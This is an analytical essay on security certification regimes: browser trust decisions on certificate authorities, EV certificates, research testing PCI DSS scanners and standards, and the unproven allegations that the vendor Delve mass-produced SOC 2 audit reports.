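The logs can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and an attacker can do damage in the hours before anyone reacts. Small organisations may not be monitoring the logs at all. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the record to different people, so observers have to compare the signed roots they receive. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required authorities in Chrome's programme to log a precertificate before they issue the certificate itself.

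It is hard to measure how much safer the web became, because there was no public record of certificates before the logs and nobody knows how many false ones existed. But the logs clearly made it easier to catch careless authorities, including the biggest.

### Removing Symantec, Entrust and others

DigiNotar was small. Comodo, a much larger authority, had suffered a breach in March 2011 and stayed on the trust lists. Mozilla explained that Comodo had contained the problem and reported it immediately, which gives other authorities a good reason to disclose breaches. But Comodo also had perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the market, and removing the compromised authority would have cut off at least 85,000 websites. Many people suspected that the largest authorities were too big to remove.

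Symantec's case tested this suspicion. The company was one of the largest certificate authorities in the world and owned several well-known brands, including VeriSign. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found certificates in the public logs that Symantec had issued for domains whose owners had not asked for them (Böck, 2017, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*). Google's main complaint, as quoted by the technology site gHacks, was that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight.

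After months of public argument, Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal of trust in Symantec's certificates. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 stopped accepting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66 rejected the riskiest certificates, those issued before June 2016. Chrome 70 rejected the rest in October 2018. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

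So browsers could remove even a very large authority, though it took about a year and a half from Google's first proposal. The delay gave the authority's customers time to find replacements, but browsers meanwhile went on accepting certificates from an issuer whose controls Google had already judged inadequate. A gradual removal would not have been safe in DigiNotar's case, because an attacker was already using false certificates.

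Chrome dropped Entrust even though it had suffered no comparable attack. In Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the Chrome team complained of six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. In one incident, Entrust had issued more than 20,000 certificates without a link the rules required, and it was slow to revoke them. The missing link probably endangered nobody, but Entrust's response worried the browser makers. Google wrote that Entrust's latest commitments resembled earlier ones it had not kept.

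Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates on 12 November 2024 but kept accepting older ones until they expired. It used the logs' timestamps to tell them apart, so Entrust could not have avoided the cut-off by backdating certificates as WoSign had.

Google used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. In its announcement, also titled *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google applied the test that an authority must bring Chrome's users more value than risk. As SecurityWeek reported, Chrome 139 showed a warning on sites with certificates issued by either company after 31 July 2025.

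Some removals in 2026 had nothing to do with misconduct. In *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), DigiCert told customers that Chrome would drop three DigiCert root certificates on 1 July because Google now wants roots used only for websites. A shrinking trust list therefore doesn't by itself show that authorities are behaving worse. Mozilla, however, was completing an earlier sanction. It had decided in 2024 to stop trusting new Entrust certificates because of the company's compliance failures, and its *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* included ending website trust for two Entrust roots, by then listed under another authority, Sectigo.

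### The rise and fall of Extended Validation

While browsers were getting stricter with certificate authorities, the authorities were selling websites a more expensive certificate called Extended Validation, or EV. An authority issues an ordinary certificate after checking only that the applicant controls the domain, but for EV it also checks the organisation behind the site, for example by phone, by letter or in person. Both certificates provide the same encryption. In 2013 VeriSign charged about $1,000 for an EV certificate and GoDaddy about $100.

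Buyers of EV certificates paid partly to have browsers show their organisation's name beside the web address, often in green. This was supposed to help people tell a real bank from a fake one, but the name could mislead even when the certificate authority had checked it correctly. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got a valid EV certificate for it, though he had no connection to the well-known payments company Stripe.

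A bigger problem was that people paid little attention to the name. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, ran a large field experiment in Chrome. They removed the EV indicator for one group of users and kept it for another, and most measures of behaviour stayed the same. In separate surveys, they tested 14 variations in how browsers display EV names and web addresses, and none significantly improved people's understanding of who was behind a login page.

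The researchers worked for Google, which had an interest in simplifying its browser. The experiment also measured ordinary browsing, so it can't rule out that the name occasionally saved a suspicious user from a fake site. But EV was meant to protect the general public, and it can't do that if hardly anyone notices when the company name is missing. EV is a fairly clear case of safety theater, even though the authorities may have checked every company properly.

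In September 2019, Chrome moved the name from the address bar to a panel that users have to click to open, and Firefox made a similar change the next month. Authorities still sell EV certificates and do the extra check on buyers, but almost no visitors will ever see the result.

### Who gave browser makers this power?

When Mozilla removed DigiNotar, a reader named Ken Dawber objected in the comments that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". He pointed out that innocent websites had bought DigiNotar's certificates, and he wanted outside parties to decide the case. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. He regretted the harm to DigiNotar's customers but thought keeping DigiNotar would endanger far more people.

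Veditz's reply was more convincing for Firefox than it is for Chrome, which now accounts for roughly two thirds of web browsing. An authority can't realistically sell certificates that don't work in Chrome, and Google reserves the right to act "at its sole discretion". Google also runs its own authority, Google Trust Services, so it is judging its competitors. Public incident reports make it harder to abuse this position, because outsiders can see whether Google treats similar failures alike, but they don't give a removed authority a way to appeal.

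Governments could police certificate issuers instead of browsers, but the Dutch government did this poorly in 2011. It assured Mozilla that DigiNotar's government certificates were safe and asked for an exemption, which Mozilla granted. Within days a government audit found otherwise, and the exemption ended. Arnbak and van Eijk report that the government also arranged for Microsoft to delay removing DigiNotar so that public services could keep running. Because the government depended on the company it was regulating, it had more to lose than Mozilla did by cutting DigiNotar off.

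The European Union has nevertheless claimed part of this power. A 2024 law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from issuers that national authorities supervise, and to display the verified identity of the site's owner, much as they once did for EV certificates. Hundreds of security researchers had warned that an earlier draft would stop browsers from dropping a dangerous issuer. The final version lets browser makers take precautionary measures if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach, but they must notify the authorities.

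## Payment card security and tests of what compliance proves

Card networks have much the same hold over shops as browser makers have over certificate authorities, because few shops can afford to turn away Visa and Mastercard. The networks have used this power to make a private standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), nearly universal. Two research teams have tested what compliance with it proves. One built an insecure shop and tried to get it certified. The other assumed perfect compliance and looked for what could still go wrong.

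### Enforcement by contract

Visa led the work on the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which came out in December 2004. Two years later, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. The standard has twelve main requirements, which cover matters such as firewalls, encryption and who may see card numbers.

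The duty to follow PCI DSS comes from contracts. US federal law doesn't require compliance, though a few states refer to the standard. A shop needs an account with an acquirer, the bank that collects its card payments, and the acquirer wants proof of compliance. The banks have to satisfy the card networks to remain members. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2019) applies the rule to anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data.

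Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) explain in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* that how closely a merchant's security is checked depends on its size. Every merchant fills in a questionnaire about its own security and hires a company to scan its systems over the internet each quarter. Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year must also have an on-site audit, and those with one to six million may need one. Most merchants are much smaller and never have an on-site audit. The longest questionnaire has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them.

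The Council approves scanning companies after trying them on a test site, but the merchant chooses and pays the scanner. Jeremiah Grossman, whose firm WhiteHat Security was an approved scanner, complained in eWeek's *Security Experts* in 2007 that some customers disputed the severity of his firm's findings because they needed to pass. The firm sent those customers to a competitor it expected to be more lenient.

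The Council does not punish anyone. Its answer to *If my business was deemed compliant but my system was still breached* (2012) refers companies to the card networks. An assessor consulted for *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) said fines for non-compliance range from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the company fixes the problem. If non-compliance leads to a breach, the company may have to pay for customers' credit monitoring or lose the right to process cards. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for lying on the questionnaire, so a dishonest merchant may pay nothing unless there is a breach.

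### Heartland, Target and Visa's defence

Heartland Payment Systems, the sixth-largest payments processor in the US, obtained its PCI DSS certification in April 2008. On 20 January 2009 it announced a breach, as Electronic Payments International reported. *Heartland Payment Processor on PCI “Probation”* (2009), a blog post by the vendor Awareity, said that over 100 million people had their cards compromised.

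In March, Visa removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay, both of which had suffered breaches, from its list of compliant processors. But Heartland could keep processing payments under special conditions. *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa’s List of PCI DSS Validated Service Providers* (Dissent, 2009) reports that Heartland passed a new assessment and was due back on the list on 4 May. DigiNotar, by comparison, went bankrupt within a month of its breach becoming public.

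Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and that November a breach exposed 40 million payment cards. Rahaman and colleagues blame insecure practices inside Target's network.

After the Heartland breach, Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of a breach, Computerworld reported. Both Heartland and RBS WorldPay had said they were compliant. Visa may still have been right, because a company can pass an assessment and let its defences lapse within months. Six years later, Visa's *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (2015) reported that most large US merchants with breaches had passed validation, but their systems no longer matched what the assessors had examined.

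An investigator could in principle prove Visa wrong by finding every required control in place at a breached company. But PCI DSS requires companies to keep intruders out and watch for them, so an investigator can easily treat the break-in itself as proof of a lapse. In February 2009, a blogger asked the Council whether a company could ever count as compliant if its firewall failed to protect card data. The Council sent an automatic reply and had not answered the question by late March, according to *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009).

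A fair test would also inspect similar companies that had not suffered a breach, to see whether lapses are unusual, preferably with investigators who didn't know which companies had been breached. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) suggests that lapses are common. Verizon checks companies some months before their annual assessments, and between 2015 and 2023 the share with every control in place ranged from 14% to 55%. Finding a lapse at every breached company is decent evidence that compliance protects companies if only 45% of ordinary companies have one, but it means very little if 86% do.

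Visa also had an interest in whether Heartland was compliant, because a breach at a compliant company would mean that Visa's preferred standard had failed, rather than that Heartland was to blame. But even if Richey was right, her defence of the standard casts doubt on the certificate, because banks and shops that relied on Heartland's place on the list were relying on an inspection that, by Visa's own account, no longer described Heartland's systems.

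### Certifying a deliberately insecure shop

If a company passes an audit with existing faults, later lapses can't explain the result. To test whether this happens, Rahaman and colleagues built a realistic online shop with 35 planted flaws. Six, such as storing customers' card security codes, were invisible from outside. The other 29 were detectable by a scanner, and 26 of those 29 should have blocked certification under the Council's rules.

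The researchers hired six scanning services, four of them on the Council's approved list. They submitted the shop to each service with every flaw active, made only the repairs that service required, and resubmitted it until it passed. All six certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

| Scanner | Advertised price | Approved by the Council | Flaws found (of 29) | Repairs demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
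| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 9 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 3 |

Scanners 1 and 4 used the same scanning system and gave the same results, although one cost six times as much as the other. The study therefore tested five distinct systems, only three of which came from approved companies. The researchers considered their sample too small to conclude that unapproved scanners perform worse than approved ones.

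Some flaws got through because the scanners missed them. None of the six detected that the shop accepted customers' passwords over an unencrypted connection, or that an attacker could insert database commands into its login forms. The second flaw is hard to detect from outside. Each scanner sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so they evidently tested the site extensively. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better.

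Certifying the shop after finding a flaw is harder to excuse. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two required a repair. Overall, five of the six did not follow the Council's scanning guidelines.

The team then wrote a scanner that could run 17 of the checks without disrupting a working business, and tried it on 1,203 live sites that take cards. It found at least one disqualifying flaw on 1,031 sites, or 86%, and a flaw of some kind on 94%. The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because acquiring banks require one. Some may never have submitted a proper report, in which case the banks were at fault for letting them trade.

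One check contributes heavily to the 86%. On 760 sites, pages loaded scripts from elsewhere without verifying that nobody had tampered with them. The researchers counted this as disqualifying, though only one of the six scanners had required them to fix it. But 43% of all the sites had two or more disqualifying flaws, so at least that many would have failed without this check.

The Council passed the paper to the companies that run its approval tests. It told the researchers that it regularly updates these tests to stop scanners from gaming them, and that it warns or removes scanners based on customer feedback. But customers have little reason to complain about a scanner that passes them too easily. Some scanning companies forbid anyone to publish comparative results, which is partly why the paper doesn't name them, so a merchant who wants a thorough scan can't easily find out who offers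 one.

### What perfect compliance allows

Stevens and colleagues looked for the risks that would remain if an organisation followed a security standard to the letter, leaving aside whether auditors do their job. They examined three American standards: PCI DSS, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rules for protecting tax data, and a standard for the electric grid.

At least three researchers read each standard line by line and recorded any rule that could leave an organisation insecure. They kept the 148 issues that everyone agreed on and rated each by how likely and how damaging a failure would be.

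The team asked four compliance experts to judge 49 of the problems. Two worked with the tax rules in New York City's government, one had long experience assessing companies against PCI DSS, and one had helped write the grid standards. Experts marked a problem "confirmed" if they had seen it in practice and "plausible" if they thought it could occur somewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Issues | Checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
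|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS 3.2) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The researchers chose a disproportionate share of serious issues for the experts to check, so the results don't show how many of the other 99 the experts would have confirmed. The payment and grid results also each rest on one person's judgment. The grid expert rated most issues only plausible, explaining that other documents in the same family of standards cover some of the risks.

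The problems with the payment card standard, PCI DSS, were often mundane. It required companies to test their defences by attacking them, but set no deadline for fixing the weaknesses these tests found. It let assessors look for wrongly stored card numbers on a sample of machines, though software could easily have searched all of them. In two places, it required assessors to make extra checks only if the company had installed an optional safeguard, which gave companies a small reason not to install it.

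A standard can even make security worse. The tax rules still required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write passwords down. Nearly half of the issues in those rules were in a section copied from older federal guidance that its authors had since updated twice. (Tables that map one AI framework onto another can carry faults across in the same way.)

Many organisations will probably do only what these standards list, because they face fines for missing an item and get little reward for going further. All four experts had seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists. Defenders of the standards can reply that nobody meant them to be complete, and that a sensible company does more than the minimum. The New York officials did more, and they rejected two of the issues because their own practices already dealt with them.

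### The audit gap and the standard gap

Rahaman and colleagues mainly documented auditors approving practices that the standard forbids, while Stevens and colleagues documented unsafe practices that it allows. Testing auditors more rigorously can reduce the first problem but not the second, because even a perfect auditor would have to pass an unsafe company that broke no rule.

The two gaps add up in a simple way. Let *s* be the share of unsafe companies whose faults the standard allows, and *m* the share of the remaining unsafe companies that auditors miss:

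share of unsafe companies that pass = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

With invented values of 20% for *s* and 40% for *m*, 52% of unsafe companies pass. Perfect auditors would reduce this to 20%. A perfect standard with the same auditors would reduce it to 40%, if those auditors missed the newly forbidden faults just as often.

People disagree about which gap a failure belongs to. In September 2018, British Airways and the electronics retailer Newegg both disclosed thefts of card details. Malicious scripts had copied the details in shoppers' browsers before they reached the companies' servers. According to Rapid7's *The Newegg Breach* (2018), both companies had followed PCI DSS, which concentrated on protecting data after it arrived. If so, this was a standard gap, and British Airways and Newegg are counterexamples to Visa's old claim. Yet Rahaman and colleagues treated unverified outside scripts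 as a violation of the same standard, which would make the scanners' failure to flag them an audit gap. When a rule is this unclear, a company and its auditor can both believe they have complied.

Revisions can close gaps in a standard, but slowly. Version 4 of PCI DSS, published in March 2022, requires companies to list and authorise the scripts on their payment pages, and companies had until 31 March 2025 to meet the last of its new rules. Stevens and colleagues heard during the drafting that version 4 would adopt one of their recommendations, to protect the whole network and not just the part that holds card data. They had to send their findings through a Council member because they found no clear channel for reporting a fault in a standard. They also tried to contact the IRS nine times and got only automated responses.

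### Evidence that the rules helped

PCI DSS has almost certainly made some shops safer. The researchers' shop had to close off a database that anyone could open without a password, and stop visitors from browsing the server's folders, to get any of the six certificates. None of the 1,203 live sites showed either flaw. The flaws that most scanners tolerated were much more common, as one would expect if merchants fix what the scan requires. But safer default settings in the underlying software could explain part of the difference, and the live checks were less thorough than a full scan.

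Verizon's figures also show that most companies had most of the required controls in place, even between assessments. In 2023, only 14.3% had every control in place at the interim check, down from a peak of 55.4% in 2016, but that measure excludes any company missing even one control. On average, only 4.5% of controls were missing.

The fall from 55.4% is also less certain than it looks. In 2018, Verizon's database was growing by about 400 assessment reports a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. But the 2023 percentages for the twelve requirements all match whole numbers of companies out of 63, which suggests the 14.3% represents nine companies. Verizon attributes part of the decline to the extra work of preparing for version 4. It also sells PCI DSS assessments, so its sample may not represent companies in general.

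These figures measure security practices, and companies that miss fewer controls don't necessarily have fewer cards stolen. Security Magazine's *Is Payment Card Security Slipping?* (2018) asserts that compliance helps prevent breaches, but gives no breach rates for compliant and non-compliant companies. Rahaman and colleagues cite an estimate that thieves compromised 60 million US payment cards in 2018. The total might have been higher without the standard, so it doesn't prove the standard useless.

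Verizon's data end just before version 4 replaced its predecessor in March 2024, and Verizon said it was too early to say whether the new version would help companies stay compliant. Companies have since begun to announce that they meet the current version, 4.0.1, as SAP (2026) did for one of its payment products. They will probably find the eleventh requirement, regular testing of their own security, the hardest to keep meeting. Only 47.6% of the companies Verizon checked in 2023 fully met it, the lowest share for any of the twelve requirements.

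## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

Card networks can fine a shop that ignores PCI DSS or stop it from taking cards. No organization has similar power over a software company that lacks a SOC 2 report, but many large customers won't buy from such a company. In March 2026, an anonymous customer accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain these reports, of mass-producing fake ones. Delve denies the accusation, which remains unproven. Accountants had publicly warned about similar practices the month before.

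### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC reports, which date from 2011. SOC 2 reports cover customers' data. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, stresses in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that a SOC 2 report is an attestation, not a certification. State law reserves these attestations for licensed certified public accountants (CPAs), and their opinion is supposed to give as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

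The AICPA's criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An examination can cover any combination of them, so two companies can both advertise a SOC 2 report even if one report covers a single category and the other covers all five.

The client also writes its own list of controls, the specific measures it takes to meet the criteria, whereas PCI DSS prescribes hundreds of them. SOC 2's flexibility is sensible, because a payroll processor and a chatbot startup face different risks. But it relies on the auditor to judge whether the controls suit the client and to design a test for each.

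There are two types of SOC 2 report. Suppose a client promises that its managers will check every three months who can open the customer database. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses whether this control is well designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also looks at records from a period of months to see whether managers did the checks. Type II is therefore much better evidence, though it covers only the listed controls during that period.

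The auditor must be independent of the client, so it cannot do management's job or advocate for the client. It must also decide what to test and reach its own conclusions. However, the client chooses and pays the auditor, as with PCI DSS scans.

The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system to use them, typically customers and prospective customers. The restriction is reasonable because a report can contain details that would help an intruder, but it also means outsiders can't normally compare an auditor's reports with one another.

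### How customers made it compulsory

A large company may buy software from hundreds of suppliers and can't inspect each one, so its purchasing department asks for a SOC 2 report instead. Pawlicki calls the report a "market imperative" for service companies. Many clients want one mainly because a contract requires it, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026).

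Vendors advertise to companies that are afraid of losing a sale. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*, describes how the vendor Scytale sent an LED truck around New York's Tech Week in June. Its message was that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and the startup didn't have it. (A joint offering launched in October 2026 pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a startup's standard for AI agents.)

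A supplier in this position needs a report soon, preferably one without embarrassing findings. It has less reason to care how thoroughly the auditor checked, unless the customer cares.

### Compliance-automation vendors

Dozens of companies now sell software that prepares clients for a SOC 2 examination. The software connects to the client's systems and gathers evidence in one place, so staff don't have to send the auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, a piece of investor research, estimates that Vanta had annual revenue of about $220 million at the time of its 2025 funding round and that its competitor Drata had $98 million in January 2025.

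Most vendors are not CPA firms and can't sign the reports, so many refer clients to accounting firms, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. The client still pays for the audit, but the auditor now depends on the vendor for further business. An auditor who annoys the vendor may lose hundreds of fees, rather than the one fee lost by annoying a single client.

Competition has also pushed prices down. Pawlicki complains of very low flat rates for what some vendors call SOC certification, and Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, says mid-sized accounting firms face intense pressure on fees. The anonymous Delve customer says Delve first quoted $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the customer threatened to go to a competitor. The lower price included work towards ISO 27001, an information-security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists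 try to break into a system. One negotiation doesn't establish a market price, but $6,000 seems too little to pay for all that work.

In the February article, Linton warned that "fast and easy" may come at the expense of quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said anyone could compare five reports from certain high-volume providers and find that only the client's logo had changed. Others worried that rushed auditors would take the client's word for things they should have tested.

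Vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible, and they are partly right. A small company that improves its access controls to pass an inexpensive examination is probably safer than one that never attempts it, and software can collect complete records where an auditor working by hand would look at a sample. The accountants also have a commercial interest, because these vendors are undercutting their firms, and the Journal of Accountancy is the AICPA's magazine. But the vendors' argument holds only if someone actually examines the client.

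### The leaked drafts

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, who met as students at MIT, founded Delve in 2023. It went through Y Combinator, a well-known startup investment programme, and raised $32 million in July 2025. Delve promised to use AI to get companies compliant in days.

In late December 2025, several hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email saying that the company had left a spreadsheet of confidential audit reports open to the public. On 19 March 2026, someone at one of those clients published an investigation under the name DeepDelver, with help from other clients. *Delve – Fake Compliance as a Service* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without doing the audit work.

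The leak contained 494 draft SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. DeepDelver searched the drafts for a few stock sentences, some of them ungrammatical, and found two of these in 493 drafts and another in 492. Some summaries, such as the one in Corporate Compliance Insights, overstate this finding by describing 493 of the 494 reports as nearly identical. The sentences came from the part of a report that describes the client's systems. Small software companies often have similar systems, and a vendor can legitimately offer them a template, so this count is weak evidence of fraud.

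The test results are more troubling because they should come from the auditor. DeepDelver says that all 259 Type II drafts contained the same tests and results. Each draft reportedly stated that the auditor could not test how the client handled security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence every time. Each also reportedly stated that the client had not made a significant change to its key staff or lost a customer whose data it would have to delete.

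It is very unlikely that all of this was true. Suppose each client independently had a 95% chance of going through the period without a significant change in key staff, which is generous for startups. The chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95^259, or less than one in 500,000.

Some drafts also contained results and a final verdict even though the client had not yet supplied its signature, company description or network diagram. The table compares the usual division of work with the one DeepDelver alleges.

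| Part of the report | Who should write it | Alleged source in the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion | Auditor | Delve's template |
| Management's statement that the report is accurate | Client, usually from a template | Template, signed by the client |
| Description of the system | Client | Template, plus a few paragraphs and diagrams from the client |
| List of controls | Client, often with the vendor's advice | Delve's template |
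| Tests and results | Auditor | Delve's template |

The innocent explanation is that these were drafts, in which the vendor filled in the expected results and left the auditor to correct them after testing. This would be bad practice because it encourages the auditor to accept the vendor's results, but it would not prove that anyone signed a false report. To find out whether anyone did, an investigator would need to compare the drafts with the signed versions and look at the auditors' working papers.

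DeepDelver's other evidence is personal experience. DeepDelver says Delve's software supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public security page that listed protections before the client had done any work. When some of the client's employees missed their security training and device checks, Delve allegedly marked them as complete, and the client then passed its audit. DeepDelver also claims that two audit firms had recently handled more than 99% of Delve's clients.

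The author is anonymous and fell out with Delve, which is a reason for caution. But the author also says their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and let customers believe them, and people don't usually invent details that make them look bad.

### Delve's denial and the break with Y Combinator

Kaushik told clients after the leak that the email's claims were false and that their audit reports were still valid. He acknowledged that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. According to TechInformed, Delve said after DeepDelver's post that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve has also said its materials are standard templates. On 24 March, Delve offered customers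 free repeat audits and penetration tests.

Some of this doesn't address DeepDelver's accusation, which is that Delve wrote conclusions for auditors who signed them without checking, not that Delve signed the reports itself. Templates could explain the shared descriptions, but they are a poor explanation for 259 identical sets of test results unless auditors replaced those results later. A repeat audit can show whether a client's controls work now, but not whether the first auditor tested them.

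Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory around 3 April. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, reportedly said the firm had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar called the departure "parting ways", according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). The Tech also quotes a statement by Kaushik that the anonymous posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context.

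By the time Delve left Y Combinator, it had also been accused of passing off another Y Combinator startup's open-source software as its own. That accusation alone could have ended the relationship, so the departure doesn't show whether Delve's audits were sound. Inc. reported that several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to competitors.

Delve faces no publicly known criminal charge, and no official body has made a finding on the allegations. Delve is a defendant in at least one civil lawsuit, which arose from a breach at a company that used a Delve client's software.

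### Breaches at Delve's clients

That client makes LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. In March 2026, malware got into LiteLLM, whose website advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification. TechCrunch confirmed in *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) that Delve had handled LiteLLM's compliance. The incident led to a data breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI systems. One resulting lawsuit names Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants, according to a Business Insider report carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Another, filed on 1 April, names only Mercor, according to ComplianceHub.

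Delve had also handled compliance for Context AI, a startup that builds AI agents, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. Trend Micro reports that malware infected Context AI in about February and that the attackers used stolen access tokens to get into the web-hosting company Vercel. They exposed settings for a reportedly limited number of customers' projects.

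These breaches are weak evidence that the reports were worthless. Delve had hundreds of clients, and some would probably have been attacked whoever audited them. TechCrunch points out that SOC 2 should cover a company's policies on the outside software it uses, but malware can still infect a company that follows them. A useful test would compare the breach rate among Delve's clients with the rate among similar startups that used other vendors, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

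### What the accounting profession did

Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review, in which another CPA firm examines some of their engagements and grades them as a firm. Secureframe, a compliance vendor, lists the grades as pass, pass with deficiencies, and fail. Peer review isn't fully independent, because a firm generally hires its own reviewer.

In May 2026, the AICPA told reviewers that reviewing a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer should pick several engagements, often about five, and check whether they have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that engagements that fall short count as "nonconforming". The firm may then receive a worse grade and have to change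 its procedures or let outsiders review its completed work.

This is an improvement because a reviewer who reads one report can't tell that it is a copy. Reading five helps most if copying is common. If half of a firm's reports come from one template, a random sample of five will include at least two of them, enough to notice the match, about 81% of the time. If only a fifth are copies, the chance falls to about 26%.

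The AICPA also planned to contact review team leaders early, starting on 1 June, if the firm under review does SOC 2 work. In some cases, a specialist will check the reviewer's conclusions under an oversight programme that dates from the mid-2010s.

Peer reviews normally come only about every three years, though, so a careless firm could sign a lot of reports in between. *Waiting for peer review cycles puts firms at risk under SQMS 1* (2026) explains that since 2026, firms have also had to evaluate their own quality management every year, regardless of when their next peer review is due. But a firm that signs reports without reading them may evaluate itself just as carelessly. Peer review also doesn't reach people who sign without a licence or never enrol in the programme. Pawlicki says they are breaking state law, which makes them a matter for state authorities.

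The ethics guidance addresses commercial pressure more directly. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 article on vendor relationships, warns that an auditor's independence may be at risk if a vendor supplies a large share of the auditor's clients, sets the deadline, or sits in on the auditor's discussions with the client. If the vendor sells the audit as part of a package and controls the fee, independence may already be impaired. Auditors also can't let a vendor promise a "100% pass rate" on their behalf. An auditor who can't remove a serious threat to independence has to turn down the work.

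On 5 February 2026, six weeks before DeepDelver's post, the AICPA announced proposed changes to the attestation standards, although they are sometimes mentioned together with the Delve affair. The changes would require firmer evidence and a more thorough assessment of risks, including fraud. *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they were partly meant for newer subjects such as sustainability. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* explains how they would also affect SOC 2 work. The AICPA expected to adopt them in 2027.

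The rules already forbade the conduct DeepDelver alleges. An auditor who ignores a duty to test controls will probably ignore a more detailed version of that duty, unless someone is more likely to check the auditor's work.

### Whether buyers read the reports

These measures mostly put pressure on auditors. The AICPA can't discipline a vendor that isn't a CPA firm, and a vendor whose auditor gets into trouble can look for another. The measures also don't change who chooses and pays the auditor, which the Gujarat experiment did change.

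The demand for easy reports comes from customers who require a report from their vendors but don't examine it. There is little evidence on how common this is, and the two accounts cited here don't include a survey. DeepDelver writes that "quite a few" of the large companies it sold to never looked at its report and just ticked an internal box. The accounting commentator Blake Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, likewise calls SOC 2 a "checkbox exercise".

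In DeepDelver's account, some buyers did check, sending detailed questionnaires and asking for the penetration test report, which didn't exist. DeepDelver's company couldn't answer honestly without endangering the sales, and it lost several when the security reviews dragged on. So a sceptical buyer could discover the problem by asking for one document, without any change to the auditing rules.

If more buyers did this, a cheap and empty report would no longer be good value. IANS suggests that companies ask how many clients an auditor has each year and whether it has a business relationship with the compliance vendor. Both questions are quick to ask and relevant to the allegations against Delve. But a careful buyer has to do the asking, while much of the benefit goes to other buyers, who get a more honest supplier without doing anything.

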